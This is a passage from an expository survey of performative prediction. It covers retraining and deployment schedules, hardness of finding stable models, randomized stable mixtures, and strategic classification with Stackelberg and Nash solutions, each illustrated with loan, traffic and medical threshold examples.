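In that simulation, the bank saw the whole population's response before each refit. A real lender sees only some borrowers and has to decide how many to observe before it changes the model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied this choice for stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method that adjusts the parameters slightly after each case to reduce the loss on that case.

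In *greedy deployment*, the learner deploys the adjusted model after every case. A learner using *lazy deployment* makes many adjustments with data from one deployed model before it deploys the next. A greedy traffic service would change its forecasts after every trip, while a lazy one would collect data for several days first.

Both methods converge to the stable model if ρ is below 1, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the noise in the data is limited. For greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable model after k cases falls in proportion to 1/k, as in ordinary training on fixed data. The model's influence slows convergence because it changes the curvature γ in the usual formula to γ − εβ. Compared with no influence, the bound eventually requires about four times as many cases if ρ is 0.5 and about a hundred times as many if ρ is 0.9.

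With enough cases per deployment, lazy deployment comes close to full retraining, because each new model is nearly the best fit to the data collected under the previous one. The number of cases must grow with each deployment, for example in proportion to kᵃ for the k-th, where a is a positive number the learner chooses. Ignoring constant factors, greedy deployment needs 10,000 cases and 10,000 deployments to reach an expected squared distance of 0.0001. Lazy deployment with a = 4 needs about 100,000 cases but only 10 deployments.

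That is often a good trade. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives the example of a social media platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared greedy and lazy deployment on a simple task, estimating the average of a quantity that equals 10 + εθ plus a little noise when the published estimate is θ. The stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε), which is 12.5 at ε = 0.2 but 100 at ε = 0.9. For a given number of cases, greedy deployment did better when the influence was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Under strong influence, greedy deployment keeps changing the data used to fit the model, since it deploys after every case. The credit simulator gave the same pattern, with greedy deployment ahead at ε = 0.001 and lazy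 deployment well ahead at ε = 100.

### Using earlier data to converge faster

The gap between the bank's forecast and 10% is multiplied by exactly ρ each round, so the theorem's rate can't be improved for retraining in general. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, then asked whether a learner could do better by keeping the data from earlier deployments, which ordinary retraining discards. In their method, the learner fits each new model to a weighted combination of old and new datasets, with weights that add up to 1. The stable models are the same as under ordinary retraining.

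The traffic service with ε = 1 shows how old data can help retraining converge. Ordinary retraining alternates between 45 and 30 minutes. If the service instead averages the data from its last two forecasts, its third forecast is 37.5 minutes, the stable forecast. The next forecast overshoots a little because the data from the forecast of 30 are still in the average, but the errors shrink toward zero.

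Averaging can slow convergence. The bank's forecasts approach 10% from one side, so including older data would keep them further from it, and the distance would eventually be multiplied by about 0.56 each round instead of 0.4. In that case the learner should extrapolate by giving the older data a negative weight.

Khorsandi and colleagues proved that averaging the last two datasets guarantees convergence in more cases under different assumptions, which measure the model's influence by changes in its predictions instead of its parameters. A ratio similar to ρ then has to be below about 1.155, compared with below 1 for ordinary retraining. They also found that, under the original assumptions, no such reuse of data can shrink the distance faster than by a factor of ρ/2 per round for some problems. These problems have very many parameters, and each deployment reveals the effect of only one more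 of them.

They tested the method in a credit simulation in which rejected applicants come back with new values for their changeable features. They measured how much a model's loss changed when the model was deployed and the population responded. Using two datasets instead of one cut this change by nearly half in the early rounds. Longer histories reduced it further, but with diminishing returns, and memory use and computing time grew in proportion to history length.

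A learner who knows the form of the response can skip most of the retraining rounds. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome is a fixed part, which he calls the stable signal, plus b times the forecast. The bank's first three forecasts are 20%, 14% and 11.6%. The changes are −6 and −2.4 points, and dividing the second by the first gives b = 0.4. The fixed part is then 14 − 0.4 × 20 = 6 points, and the stable forecast is 6/(1 − 0.4) = 10%. Two refits are enough, even if retraining would never have converged. But the method works only if the response is linear and stays the same between rounds. If the economy changes in the meantime, the ratio of the two changes no longer equals b.

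Hardt also shows that penalizing large predictions can make retraining converge however strong the feedback is. Suppose people would watch a video for 2 minutes on its merits, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes because the platform displays the video more prominently. Retraining then raises the forecast without limit, and the formula for the stable forecast gives an impossible −4 minutes. If the platform adds the square of the prediction to its loss, the best fit is half the observed watch time, and retraining settles at a forecast of 4 minutes.

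At that point people watch for 8 minutes, so the forecast is badly wrong, but it is still useful for ranking. A second video worth 3 minutes on its merits would get a forecast of 6, so the forecasts keep the 2 to 3 ratio of the videos' merits. That holds only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Otherwise, the platform could rank a worse video higher because its audience responds more to prominent display.

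A penalty therefore makes retraining converge, but it does so by changing which models are stable. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn that a penalty large enough to bring ρ below 1 may eliminate the meaningful stable models.

### Stable models that are hard to compute

Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is even slightly above 1. This makes it very unlikely that any efficient method, whether retraining or something cleverer, can always find a stable model in that range. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and no known method efficiently solves the hardest of them, called PPAD-complete, in every case. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is also PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for either problem would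 give one for the other.

The result holds even for squared error and a linear response. The difficulty comes from the limits on the parameters. Without them, finding a stable model would only require solving linear equations like the bank's θ = 0.06 + 0.4θ, even with many parameters. With limits, each parameter of a stable model may be at the bottom of its range, at the top or in between, and each combination gives a different set of equations. For 20 parameters, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

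To see why the difficulty begins so close to 1, take any hard problem of finding a point x that a function T leaves unchanged. Let deploying the model x produce the data point

z = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).

With squared error the best fit is z itself, so a model is stable exactly when T leaves it unchanged. If λ is small, each refit stays close to the model it replaces, and ρ is only slightly above 1. The underlying problem is as hard as before, but every model is now almost stable, so the difficulty appears only when a precise answer is required. With a tolerance of 0.001, the theorem gives hard cases with ρ no higher than about 1.07. With a looser tolerance, the hard cases it gives have a larger ρ.

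PPAD-completeness is evidence that these problems are hard, but nobody has proved that efficient methods for them are impossible. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on whether such methods exist. If a learner can find out about the world only by deploying models and seeing which model fits the resulting data best, the number of deployments it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

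At ρ = 1 exactly, retraining can cycle forever, but the learner can still find a stable model efficiently with a different method. A refit is never further from a stable model than the deployed model was, so the learner can rule out every model that is closer to the deployed model than to the refit. When the traffic service with ε = 1 deploys a forecast of 45, the refit is 30, so the stable forecast is at most 37.5. When it deploys 30, the refit is 45, so the stable forecast is also at least 37.5, leaving only 37.5. With more parameters, each deployment still rules out a large part of the remaining range. Above ρ = 1, the refit may move away from every stable model, though Anagnostides and colleagues show that a version of the method still works when ρ is very slightly above 1.

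*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, from September 2026, extends the positive result to learners who see only a finite sample after each deployment. It proves that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of a suitable stable mixture of models gives a single stable model. The number of deployments doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas retraining needs hundreds of rounds when ρ is 0.99.

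The hard cases are artificial, and problems with more structure may be easier. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that this is true of finding a stable model in the standard version of the loan problem, where applicants alter their features to get a better decision, but they leave the question open. Aiming for the optimal model instead wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because earlier work showed that finding it is computationally intractable in general for that problem. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that it is hard even to find a classifier that no single change of label would improve.

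### Populations that respond only in part

All of these results assume that the deployed model is the only thing that changes the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, consider a population in which a share α of the data comes from a source that the model doesn't affect. The distribution in round t is

(1 − α) × D(θ) + α × Pₜ,

where Pₜ may change over time for reasons of its own, such as the season or a new law.

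Since only the share 1 − α responds, retraining contracts by the factor (1 − α)ρ instead of ρ. A population with ρ = 1.3 would be beyond the original guarantee, but if 30% of the data doesn't depend on the model, the factor is 0.91 and retraining is stable again. The condition on the sensitivity loosens from ε < γ/β to

ε < γ/((1 − α)β).

But if Pₜ keeps changing, so does the stable model, and the retrained model lags behind it. Suppose the stable model moves one unit in the same direction every round. The retrained model ends up trailing by up to two units if the contraction factor is 0.5, and up to ten if it is 0.9. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure success by *regret*, the total extra loss compared with deploying the current stable model in every round. Their bound on regret grows with the total distance the stable model moves.

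They tested this on data from 30,000 credit card holders, with some simulated applicants who adjusted their features in response to the model and others who didn't. Regret fell as the unresponsive group's share grew, provided that group stayed the same. If the group changed at random every round, a larger share raised regret, and retraining did best when the share shrank quickly. An unresponsive group therefore makes retraining more stable, but it helps the learner only if the group is fairly steady.

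## Stability through randomizing over models

When the data respond strongly to a model, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-complete, and when the data change abruptly at a cutoff, one may not exist. Farina and Perdomo showed in 2026 that a learner can avoid both problems by keeping several models and choosing among them at random.

A *mixture* μ gives each of several models a probability. The learner draws a model θ from μ and deploys it, and the data then come from D(θ). To judge the mixture, one pools the data from all the draws and asks whether some single model θ′ would have done better on the pool. The *stability gap* is

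Gap(μ) = average of DPR(θ, θ) − the lowest average of DPR(θ, θ′) for any one θ′,

where both averages are over models θ drawn from μ. A mixture is stable if its gap is zero or less, and approximately stable if the gap is small. For a mixture with only one model in it, this is the original definition of stability.

### The threshold example

In the earlier example of the doctors, patients fall ill unless their forecast risk is 50% or more, in which case they get a treatment that always works. No single forecast is stable there, and neither is an even mixture of 0 and 1:

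| Forecast drawn | What happens | Its own loss | Loss of a fixed 0 | Loss of a fixed ½ | Loss of a fixed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone falls ill | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | Nobody falls ill | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The mixture has a loss of 1, but a fixed forecast of ½ would have a loss of 0.25 on the same pooled data, a gap of 0.75.

An even mixture of the forecasts ½ + δ and ½ − δ does much better if δ is small. Nobody falls ill after the higher forecast and everyone does after the lower one, so both forecasts miss by ½ + δ and have a squared loss of (½ + δ)², or ¼ + δ + δ². Across the two forecasts, half of the people fall ill, so the best fixed forecast for these pooled outcomes is ½, with a loss of ¼. The mixture's loss is therefore higher by δ + δ², which is about 0.01 for forecasts of 49% and 51%.

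In this example the gap can be made arbitrarily small but never zero. Any forecast other than ½ has a loss above ¼ on the data it produces. If the learner always forecasts ½, nobody falls ill, and a forecast of 0 would have had zero loss.

### From low regret to stability

To find such mixtures, Farina and Perdomo use algorithms from online learning. In each round of online learning, the learner chooses a model, and an opponent who has seen the choice picks the data. After T rounds, the learner's regret is

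Regret = total loss of the models it chose − total loss of the best single model in hindsight.

Lee and Zrnic instead measured regret, as described in the previous section, against the current stable model. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero no matter what the opponent does.

The theorem applies to a learner that runs any deterministic no-regret algorithm, deploys each model the algorithm produces, and observes a case from the resulting data. An even mixture of all T models then has an expected gap of at most Regret/T.

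For strongly convex losses, one such algorithm is *follow the leader*. Unlike ordinary retraining, it fits each new model to all the data so far. In the threshold example, its forecast is the share of past outcomes that were illnesses. If it starts at 0, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching ½. Its average regret is 0.025 after 100 rounds and 0.003 after 1,000. Outcomes in this example are deterministic, so these figures are also the exact gaps of the two mixtures. Retraining on the latest outcome alone has an average regret of 0.75 however long it runs.

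The proof compares the learner's models with any fixed alternative model. The gap depends on how much better the alternative would do on average on the data from each deployed model, while regret depends on how much better it did on the cases the learner actually saw. Because the learner chooses each round's model before the case is drawn from D(θ), the difference between the expected and observed advantage averages zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds. On average over possible runs, the gap therefore reduces to the average regret. For a single run, Farina and Perdomo prove a high-probability version with an extra error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

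This argument doesn't depend on the distribution map, because a no-regret algorithm works against any opponent, as do the calibration algorithms in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Unlike that paper's stability result, the theorem isn't limited to yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, and it allows the model to change people's features.

The theorem also covers losses that earlier proofs excluded, such as squared error for a linear model with several features. This loss isn't strongly convex on a single case, because one applicant's record can't determine every weight. But no-regret algorithms exist for it, as they do for any convex loss with bounded slopes on a bounded range of models.

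Several learners can reach a stable mixture together. Suppose every navigation service in a city runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, then one past round is picked at random and each service deploys its model from that round. On average, no service could do better by switching to a fixed model. Earlier guarantees required a limit on the services' combined influence that becomes harder to meet as their number grows. But the services must all use the same randomly chosen round, so competing companies would need to coordinate.

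The argument works even if the data depend on every model deployed so far, as when borrowers remember a bank's earlier policies. But then it shows only that no fixed model would have done better on the data produced by the sequence of models the bank actually deployed. If the bank later drew one of those models at random, its borrowers would have a different history.

### Stability without accuracy

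In the threshold example, the stable mixture's forecasts are almost useless to a patient. Forecasts of 49% and 51% both suggest roughly even odds, but illness is certain after the first and impossible after the second. The loss is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. Anyone who knew which forecast the learner had drawn could predict every outcome. The mixture still counts as stable because the definition compares it only with fixed models, not with rules that depend on the draw.

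No forecast in this example has a performative risk below 0.25, so the mixture is also close to optimal. That isn't true in general, as shown by the earlier example of an event whose probability stays within a point of the forecast.

This kind of randomizing can't reduce the loss below that of the best single model. The data depend on which model is drawn, so the mixture's loss is the average of its models' performative risks, and an average is never lower than the smallest value in it.

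### Who observes the draw

In Death in Damascus, by contrast, randomizing makes the man better off, because Death responds to his probabilities and can't foresee how the coin will land. In Farina and Perdomo's mixtures, the data respond to the model actually drawn. For example, when a school gives extra help to students below a cutoff, a student's treatment depends only on the drawn model's forecast.

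If Death could see the coin land, he would always be in the same city as the man, so randomizing would be worth 0. It wouldn't be stable either. When the man stays in Damascus with probability d, Death is there with probability d too. With Death's probabilities held fixed and survival worth 10 as before, always staying would be worth 10(1 − d) and always fleeing would be worth 10d. One of these is at least 5, so every mixture of the two cities has a gap of at least 5.

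This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no algorithm has low regret in this game. In each round, Death sees which city the man picks and goes there. The man scores 0 every time, while the better of the two cities would have averaged at least 5 in hindsight. Low regret is possible in the threshold problem because the learner can make forecasts between 0 and 1. If it could forecast only 0 or 1, every mixture of the two would have a gap of at least 0.5.

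Intermediate models don't guarantee stability if the loss isn't convex. In an example from *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, the model θ is a number from 0 to 1, the data point z always equals the deployed model, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². The loss is lower the farther the model is from the data. This is like letting the man hide anywhere along a road when Death always goes to the spot he picks. Every mixture has a gap of at least ¼.

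If Death sees the man's policy but not his act, the theorem applies, with policies in the role of models. It helps even when Death goes to whichever city the man is more likely to be in, a case where no single policy is ratifiable. Suppose the man chooses with equal probability between two policies, staying in Damascus with probability 0.51 and staying with probability 0.49. Death learns which policy he drew, but not which city he goes to. Each policy is then worth 4.9, while any fixed policy would average 5 against the same behaviour by Death, so the gap is only 0.1.

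Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent can choose a mixture. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains that in James M. Joyce's version of causal decision theory, an agent with a chance device can choose to randomize. In the models of Skyrms and Huttegger, she can choose only a city, and a probability between 0 and 1 means she is still undecided. Farina and Perdomo's learner needs an actual chance device.

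Someone who randomizes over models can sometimes do better by revealing the draw than by hiding it. In *strategic classification*, applicants alter their features to get a favourable decision from a classifier. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) assumes that applicants maximize their expected utility over the mixture of classifiers they might face. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) also finds that showing applicants the drawn classifier before they respond can help the learner. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) explains that the learner's average regret may never shrink if the draw stays hidden, but can shrink to zero if the learner reveals it.

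The regret in those papers is *Stackelberg regret*, which scores each alternative classifier on how applicants would have responded to it. A learner with low Stackelberg regret does nearly as well as the best single classifier, so low Stackelberg regret is closer to optimality than to stability. It is harder to measure because the learner sees only altered features and can't always tell what an applicant would have done under another classifier. One remedy is to accept everyone in a few randomly chosen rounds, so that applicants have no reason to alter their features in those rounds.

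Farina and Perdomo's theorem has a weaker feedback requirement, but the learner must still know enough about each case to calculate the loss other models would have had on it. A bank that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid can't do this for those applicants without further assumptions.

### Fewer deployments

A no-regret algorithm can need many deployments. In the threshold example, follow the leader takes about 7,200 to bring the gap below 0.0005. The September 2026 follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, gives a faster method for convex losses.

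After each deployment, the learner uses the data the deployed model produced to estimate the slope of the loss at that model. The slope shows which side contains the better-fitting models, and the learner discards the other side. It then deploys a model near the middle of what remains.

With one parameter, this amounts to repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts. In the threshold example, the learner first forecasts ½. Nobody falls ill, so it discards all higher forecasts. It then forecasts ¼, everyone falls ill, and it discards all lower forecasts. The next forecasts are ⅜ and 7/16, and later ones approach ½ from below. When the remaining range is small enough, the learner calculates how to weight the models it has already tried, which takes no further deployments. After 10 deployments, an even mixture of the first and last forecasts has a gap just under 0.0005.

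For a model with d parameters, the number of deployments needed grows roughly in proportion to d × log(1/α), where α is the largest gap the learner will accept. The paper proves that when α is below about 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case. Ignoring constants, ten parameters and a gap of 0.001 require about 70 deployments. Online gradient descent would need about a million, because its guarantee for convex losses requires a number proportional to 1/α². But gradient descent's requirement doesn't grow with d if the slopes and the range of models stay bounded, so it may need fewer deployments for a model with many millions of parameters.

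If ρ is at most 1, averaging the mixture's parameters gives a single stable model. Averaging fails in the threshold example, where the average of ½ and a slightly lower forecast is just below ½. If the learner deployed that average alone, every patient would go untreated and fall ill.

### Randomizing in practice

Many institutions can't or won't choose a model at random. A lender that has to justify its rejections would have to tell some applicants that they would have been accepted under a different draw. The threshold example is worse, because the treatment always works and who gets it depends on the draw. The stable mixture leaves about half the patients untreated, and the loss doesn't penalize this because it measures only forecast error.

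How often the model is drawn also matters. If a bank draws a new model for every applicant, borrowers may learn of the practice and respond to the mixture, so the data would no longer come from D(θ). Drawing one model for a whole year avoids this, but the year's records may then strongly favour a different model. After a year of 51% forecasts, for example, no patient has fallen ill, so a forecast of zero looks perfect. The mixture looks stable only if analysts pool the records from many draws without separating them by model.

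Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem explains why common training methods don't cause runaway feedback loops. Their explanation is only partly convincing, because the theorem is about a model drawn at random from all those trained so far, and a company that retrains normally deploys the newest one. Under follow the leader, the forecasts in the threshold example settle near ½, but each would be unstable if the learner deployed it alone.

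## Committing first or responding: Stackelberg and Nash solutions

The loan simulation, in which applicants shift their features to look creditworthy, is an example of strategic classification. The usual model of such cases is a game in which an institution announces a classifier, such as a rule for accepting loan applicants, and the applicants then alter their features. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, traces this version to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and others. An applicant with true features x presents whichever features x′ give the highest value of

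benefit of the decision on x′ − cost of changing x to x′.

In the basic model, these changes don't affect whether the applicant would repay. An applicant who opens extra credit cards to raise a credit score is no more creditworthy than before.

Suppose a bank accepts everyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff. Applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 20 to 100. An applicant with a true score of 60 has a 50% chance of repaying, and each additional point raises that chance by one percentage point. The bank's loss is the share of applicants who are accepted and default or who are rejected but would have repaid. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 20 points to get a loan.

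If the bank sets the cutoff at 60, everyone with a true score of at least 40 is accepted, and the bank misclassifies 35% of applicants. If it anticipates the response and sets the cutoff at 80, only people with true scores of at least 60 find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff. The error rate falls to 30%, the lowest any cutoff can achieve.

### How the two standards match the two games

The cutoff of 80 is the bank's *Stackelberg solution*, the best commitment for a player who moves first when the other side observes the move and responds. It is also the performatively optimal model. If D(θ) describes the population after everyone has made their best response to θ, the performative risk PR(θ) is the bank's loss from committing to θ. This requires that people finish responding before the bank measures its loss, and that there is a rule for what they do when two responses are equally good for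 them. In examples such as the biased coin, nobody chooses a response, so "Stackelberg" is only an analogy.

A performatively stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, as in Oesterheld and colleagues' forecasting game. Here the bank takes the altered scores as given, as it does when it retrains. With a cutoff of 80, everyone with a true score between 60 and 80 presents a score of 80, so no presented scores fall between 60 and 80. Lowering the cutoff to 65 would change no decision on these data, and raising it would reject people who mostly repay. The bank has no reason to change the cutoff, so 80 is stable as well as optimal.

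Every other cutoff from 70 to 80 is stable too. At 70, the people crowded at the cutoff have true scores from 50 to 70, and half of them repay, so the bank breaks even by accepting them. At any lower cutoff, most of the people crowded there would default, so the bank would prefer a slightly higher cutoff that excludes them.

If each model has exactly one best response, a model is stable if and only if the model and that response form a Nash equilibrium. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a decision-maker and a single responding agent. If people have several equally good responses, an equilibrium may include one that D(θ) leaves out, and its model need not be stable. An equilibrium in which the institution randomizes also doesn't give a single stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues use the correspondence in one of their hardness proofs, where they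 turn a two-player game into a specially built strategic classification problem whose stable points yield approximate equilibria of the game.

Writers on the subject don't always use these names carefully. An appendix to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* pairs the Nash equilibrium with performative optimality, although the optimal model generally isn't an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Podimata treats "strategic classification" and "performative prediction" as names for the same field, but performative prediction also covers data that change without anyone gaming the model. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, say more cautiously that stable points "closely relate" to Nash equilibria in which neither side randomizes.

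When the response to each model is unique, the bank does at least as well by moving first as it does in equilibrium, because it could always commit to its equilibrium model and get the same response. But the bank may have to resist refitting afterwards, just as Kydland and Prescott's government has to resist the temptation to inflate.

### When some people don't respond

The stable cutoffs in the example exist only because every applicant games the score. Suppose 10% of applicants never alter theirs. With a cutoff of 80, the bank rejects those of them with scores between 60 and 80, even though most would repay. Nobody else presents a score in that range, so the bank lowers the cutoff to 60 when it refits. Strategic applicants with true scores from 40 to 60 then raise their scores to 60. Most of them default, so the bank raises the cutoff to just above their new scores, and they raise their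 scores again to meet it.

The cutoff climbs in small steps to about 69.7. By then the crowd contains nearly as many people who repay as people who default, and the bank is also turning away unaltered applicants who would repay. Refitting drops the cutoff back to 60, and the cycle repeats.

Jagadeesan and colleagues studied cutoffs on one feature, where the chance of a good outcome rises with that feature. They proved that if some but not all people are unresponsive, no cutoff is even locally stable, meaning stable against small changes. In a simulation with 100,000 people, retraining converged when everyone was strategic but swung widely when a tiny share was unresponsive.

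Lee and Zrnic, by contrast, found that an unresponsive group makes retraining more likely to converge. The results differ because Lee and Zrnic assume a strongly convex loss and data that change continuously with the model, whereas in the cutoff problem each decision is either right or wrong and people jump to the exact cutoff.

Real populations don't seem to jump so precisely. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best rates. If people had gamed the cutoff perfectly, there would be a gap just below 620 and a cluster at 620, but the distribution looks smooth. They also cite a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and others, in which an app paid people if it predicted that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, but by widely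 varying amounts.

The proposed fix is a *noisy response* model, in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. The population then changes smoothly with the cutoff, and a locally stable cutoff exists even when some people don't respond at all.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found that, under mild conditions, assuming perfect gaming also leads to the highest optimal cutoff of any model of behaviour they compared. In all of these models, nobody spends more on gaming than a loan is worth, and nobody loses a loan because the cutoff falls. If the bank set its cutoff at 80 and nobody altered their scores, it would needlessly reject everyone between 60 and 80. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this "over-defense" and attribute it to people who find the effort of gaming more painful than the standard model assumes. They also describe the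 opposite error, in which anxious applicants game more than they need to and a classifier built for minimal gaming accepts too many.

### Update frequency and the order of play

The order of moves isn't always fixed in advance. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on how often the institution updates its model compared with how fast people adapt.

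If a company leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past that filter. But if the company retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers in effect move first. The current filter hardly matters to them, and they do best to write emails that will do well against the filter the company trains *after* seeing those emails. Ride-sharing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then returning.

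In the model, the faster side makes many updates for each update by the slower side. The population learns well enough that its average regret shrinks to zero.

- A *proactive* institution updates more slowly than people adapt. If its performative risk is convex and it searches for models with a low loss after people respond, its average loss approaches that of its own Stackelberg solution.
- A *reactive* institution updates faster than people adapt. Ordinary gradient descent on the current data can be enough, and average losses on both sides approach those of the Stackelberg solution in which the *population* leads.

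An institution doesn't become an effective leader just by updating slowly. If it waits for people to respond fully and then refits, it is doing repeated retraining, which can only settle at a stable model.

Zrnic and colleagues found standard learning problems in which both the institution and the population do better when the population leads. In one, the institution predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people shift their features to raise their predictions. Suppose there is one feature, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals the feature's original value plus noise. People can add up to 2 to the feature. The institution's prediction is a weight times the altered feature, and its loss is half the squared error.

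| | Amount people add | Weight on the feature | Institution's loss beyond the noise | Average rise in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Population leads | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the population leads, people hold back because they expect the institution to retrain. If they all added 2, the retrained weight would fall to 0.2 and their predictions would rise by only 0.4. The population-led solution is neither stable nor optimal in the earlier sense, because D(θ) assumes that people respond fully to a fixed model. If the weight were fixed at 0.5, they would add 2, and the institution's loss beyond the noise would rise to 0.625.

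Two features of this example limit what it shows. First, the regression has no constant term, and with one the institution could subtract a shift that is the same for everyone. Second, the population acts as a single player. In a real population, one applicant's shift would barely affect the retrained weight, so each person would gain by adding 2 while the others added 1. Applicants would have to coordinate to avoid this, as the ride-sharing drivers did.

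Zrnic and colleagues also studied a logistic regression problem in which only people with negative outcomes alter their features, and proved that neither side prefers the institution to lead. In simulations, both sides did strictly better when the population led, provided that people could change their features a lot and positive outcomes weren't too common. When 90% of outcomes were positive, or when people could make only small changes, it made no difference in the long run who led.

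### Finding the optimal model

Retraining doesn't look for the optimal model, so an institution that wants it must learn how people would respond to models it hasn't deployed.

The learner can estimate the distribution map and then optimize against the estimate. Hardt's shortcut to the stable forecast relied on the same idea. Suppose the bank that forecasts a default rate knows that the rate responds linearly to its forecast. It can deploy forecasts of 10% and 20%, infer the whole map from the results, and calculate that a forecast of 0% is optimal without deploying that forecast.

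Miller and colleagues developed this method for maps in which the data shift linearly with the model's weights. The learner deploys randomly chosen models, uses regression to estimate how the data shift, and collects more data under a model with all weights at zero. It then minimizes the performative risk computed from the estimated map. In the loan simulation, a few thousand samples were enough, while a gradient-free search hadn't fully converged after a million.

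The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the assumed form matches the true map. If defaults rise steeply only at high forecasts, a line fitted through the results at forecasts of 10% and 20% gives the wrong answer at 0%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarize an analysis by Lin and Zrnic, who found that more data removes the sampling error but not the error from a wrong form. With little data, a slightly wrong model of the response can still do better than methods that assume no form.

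Past records can sometimes replace new experiments. If predictions affect only outcomes, the learner can treat each past prediction as another feature and estimate its effect. But a deterministic model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, so the records may not separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Random variation in past predictions solves this problem if the records include those predictions.

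In a *derivative-free search*, the learner deploys slightly altered versions of its current model and moves toward those with lower losses, so it doesn't need a model of the response. At the bank's stable forecast of 10%, retraining leaves the forecast unchanged. But deploying 9% gives a loss of 0.0868 and deploying 11% gives 0.0932, so the bank should lower its forecast. This difference is small, and the bank would need roughly 11,000 borrowers under each forecast for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The search also needs the performative risk to be convex.

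If the risk isn't convex, the learner can explore more widely, as in a *bandit problem*, where a gambler must try several slot machines to learn which pays best. The bank has an advantage over the gambler. After deploying θ, it can calculate any other model's loss on the resulting data, and it knows that this loss can't be too far from the other model's performative risk:

DPR(θ, θ′) − L_zε × distance ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) + L_zε × distance.

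Here "distance" means the distance between θ and θ′, and L_z and ε are the constants from the bound on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. For the bank, L_z is 1 and ε is 0.4. Deploying the 10% forecast once rules out every forecast above 50%, because even the lowest losses they could have exceed 0.09.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm from 2022 that uses such bounds to decide which model to try next. The algorithm guarantees a limit on the average extra loss, but when the model influences the data, this limit shrinks much more slowly over the rounds as the number of parameters grows. In the worst case with ten parameters, halving the limit takes about 4,000 times as many rounds.

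| Method | What the learner must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the map, then optimize | The form of the response | Lasting error if the form is wrong |
| Derivative-free search | That the performative risk is convex | Many deployments and samples |
| Bandit exploration | Limits on the sensitivity and the loss | Rounds that can grow exponentially with the number of parameters |

Unless its past records are good enough, an institution using any of these methods has to experiment on people with models it expects to replace. If borrowers take years to adjust, each trial also takes years.

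### Learning or steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the performative risk in another way, which helps to explain why people disagree about which solution to want. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + (PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ)).

The first part is the new model's loss on the current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracketed part is the change in that loss once people respond to the new model, and reducing it is steering.

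When the bank replaces its stable forecast with the optimal one, its loss on the current data rises by 0.01, and steering then lowers its loss by 0.04. More generally, all of the improvement from replacing a stable model with an optimal one comes from steering, because no model has a lower loss than the stable model on the data the stable model produces.

The first arguments for the optimal model are its lower loss and the echo-chamber problem with stable models. Miller and colleagues add that an institution can include social goals, such as a low default rate, in its loss, and that finding the optimal model takes these goals into account while retraining ignores them.

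The objection is that the institution reduces its loss by changing other people's lives. In the bank example this helps borrowers, because fewer of them default. But defaults nearly double when the lender that profits from penalty fees moves from its stable forecast to its optimal one.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines *social burden* as the average cost of getting accepted for people who deserve it. In the cutoff example, applicants who would repay need to add an average of 13.5 points to reach the optimal cutoff of 80, but only 8.3 to reach the stable cutoff of 70. The lower cutoff raises the bank's error rate only from 30% to 31.25%. The paper proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, every Nash equilibrium other than the Stackelberg solution places a lower burden on individuals. It also finds that the gap in burden between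 two groups grows rapidly as gaming becomes harder for one of them.

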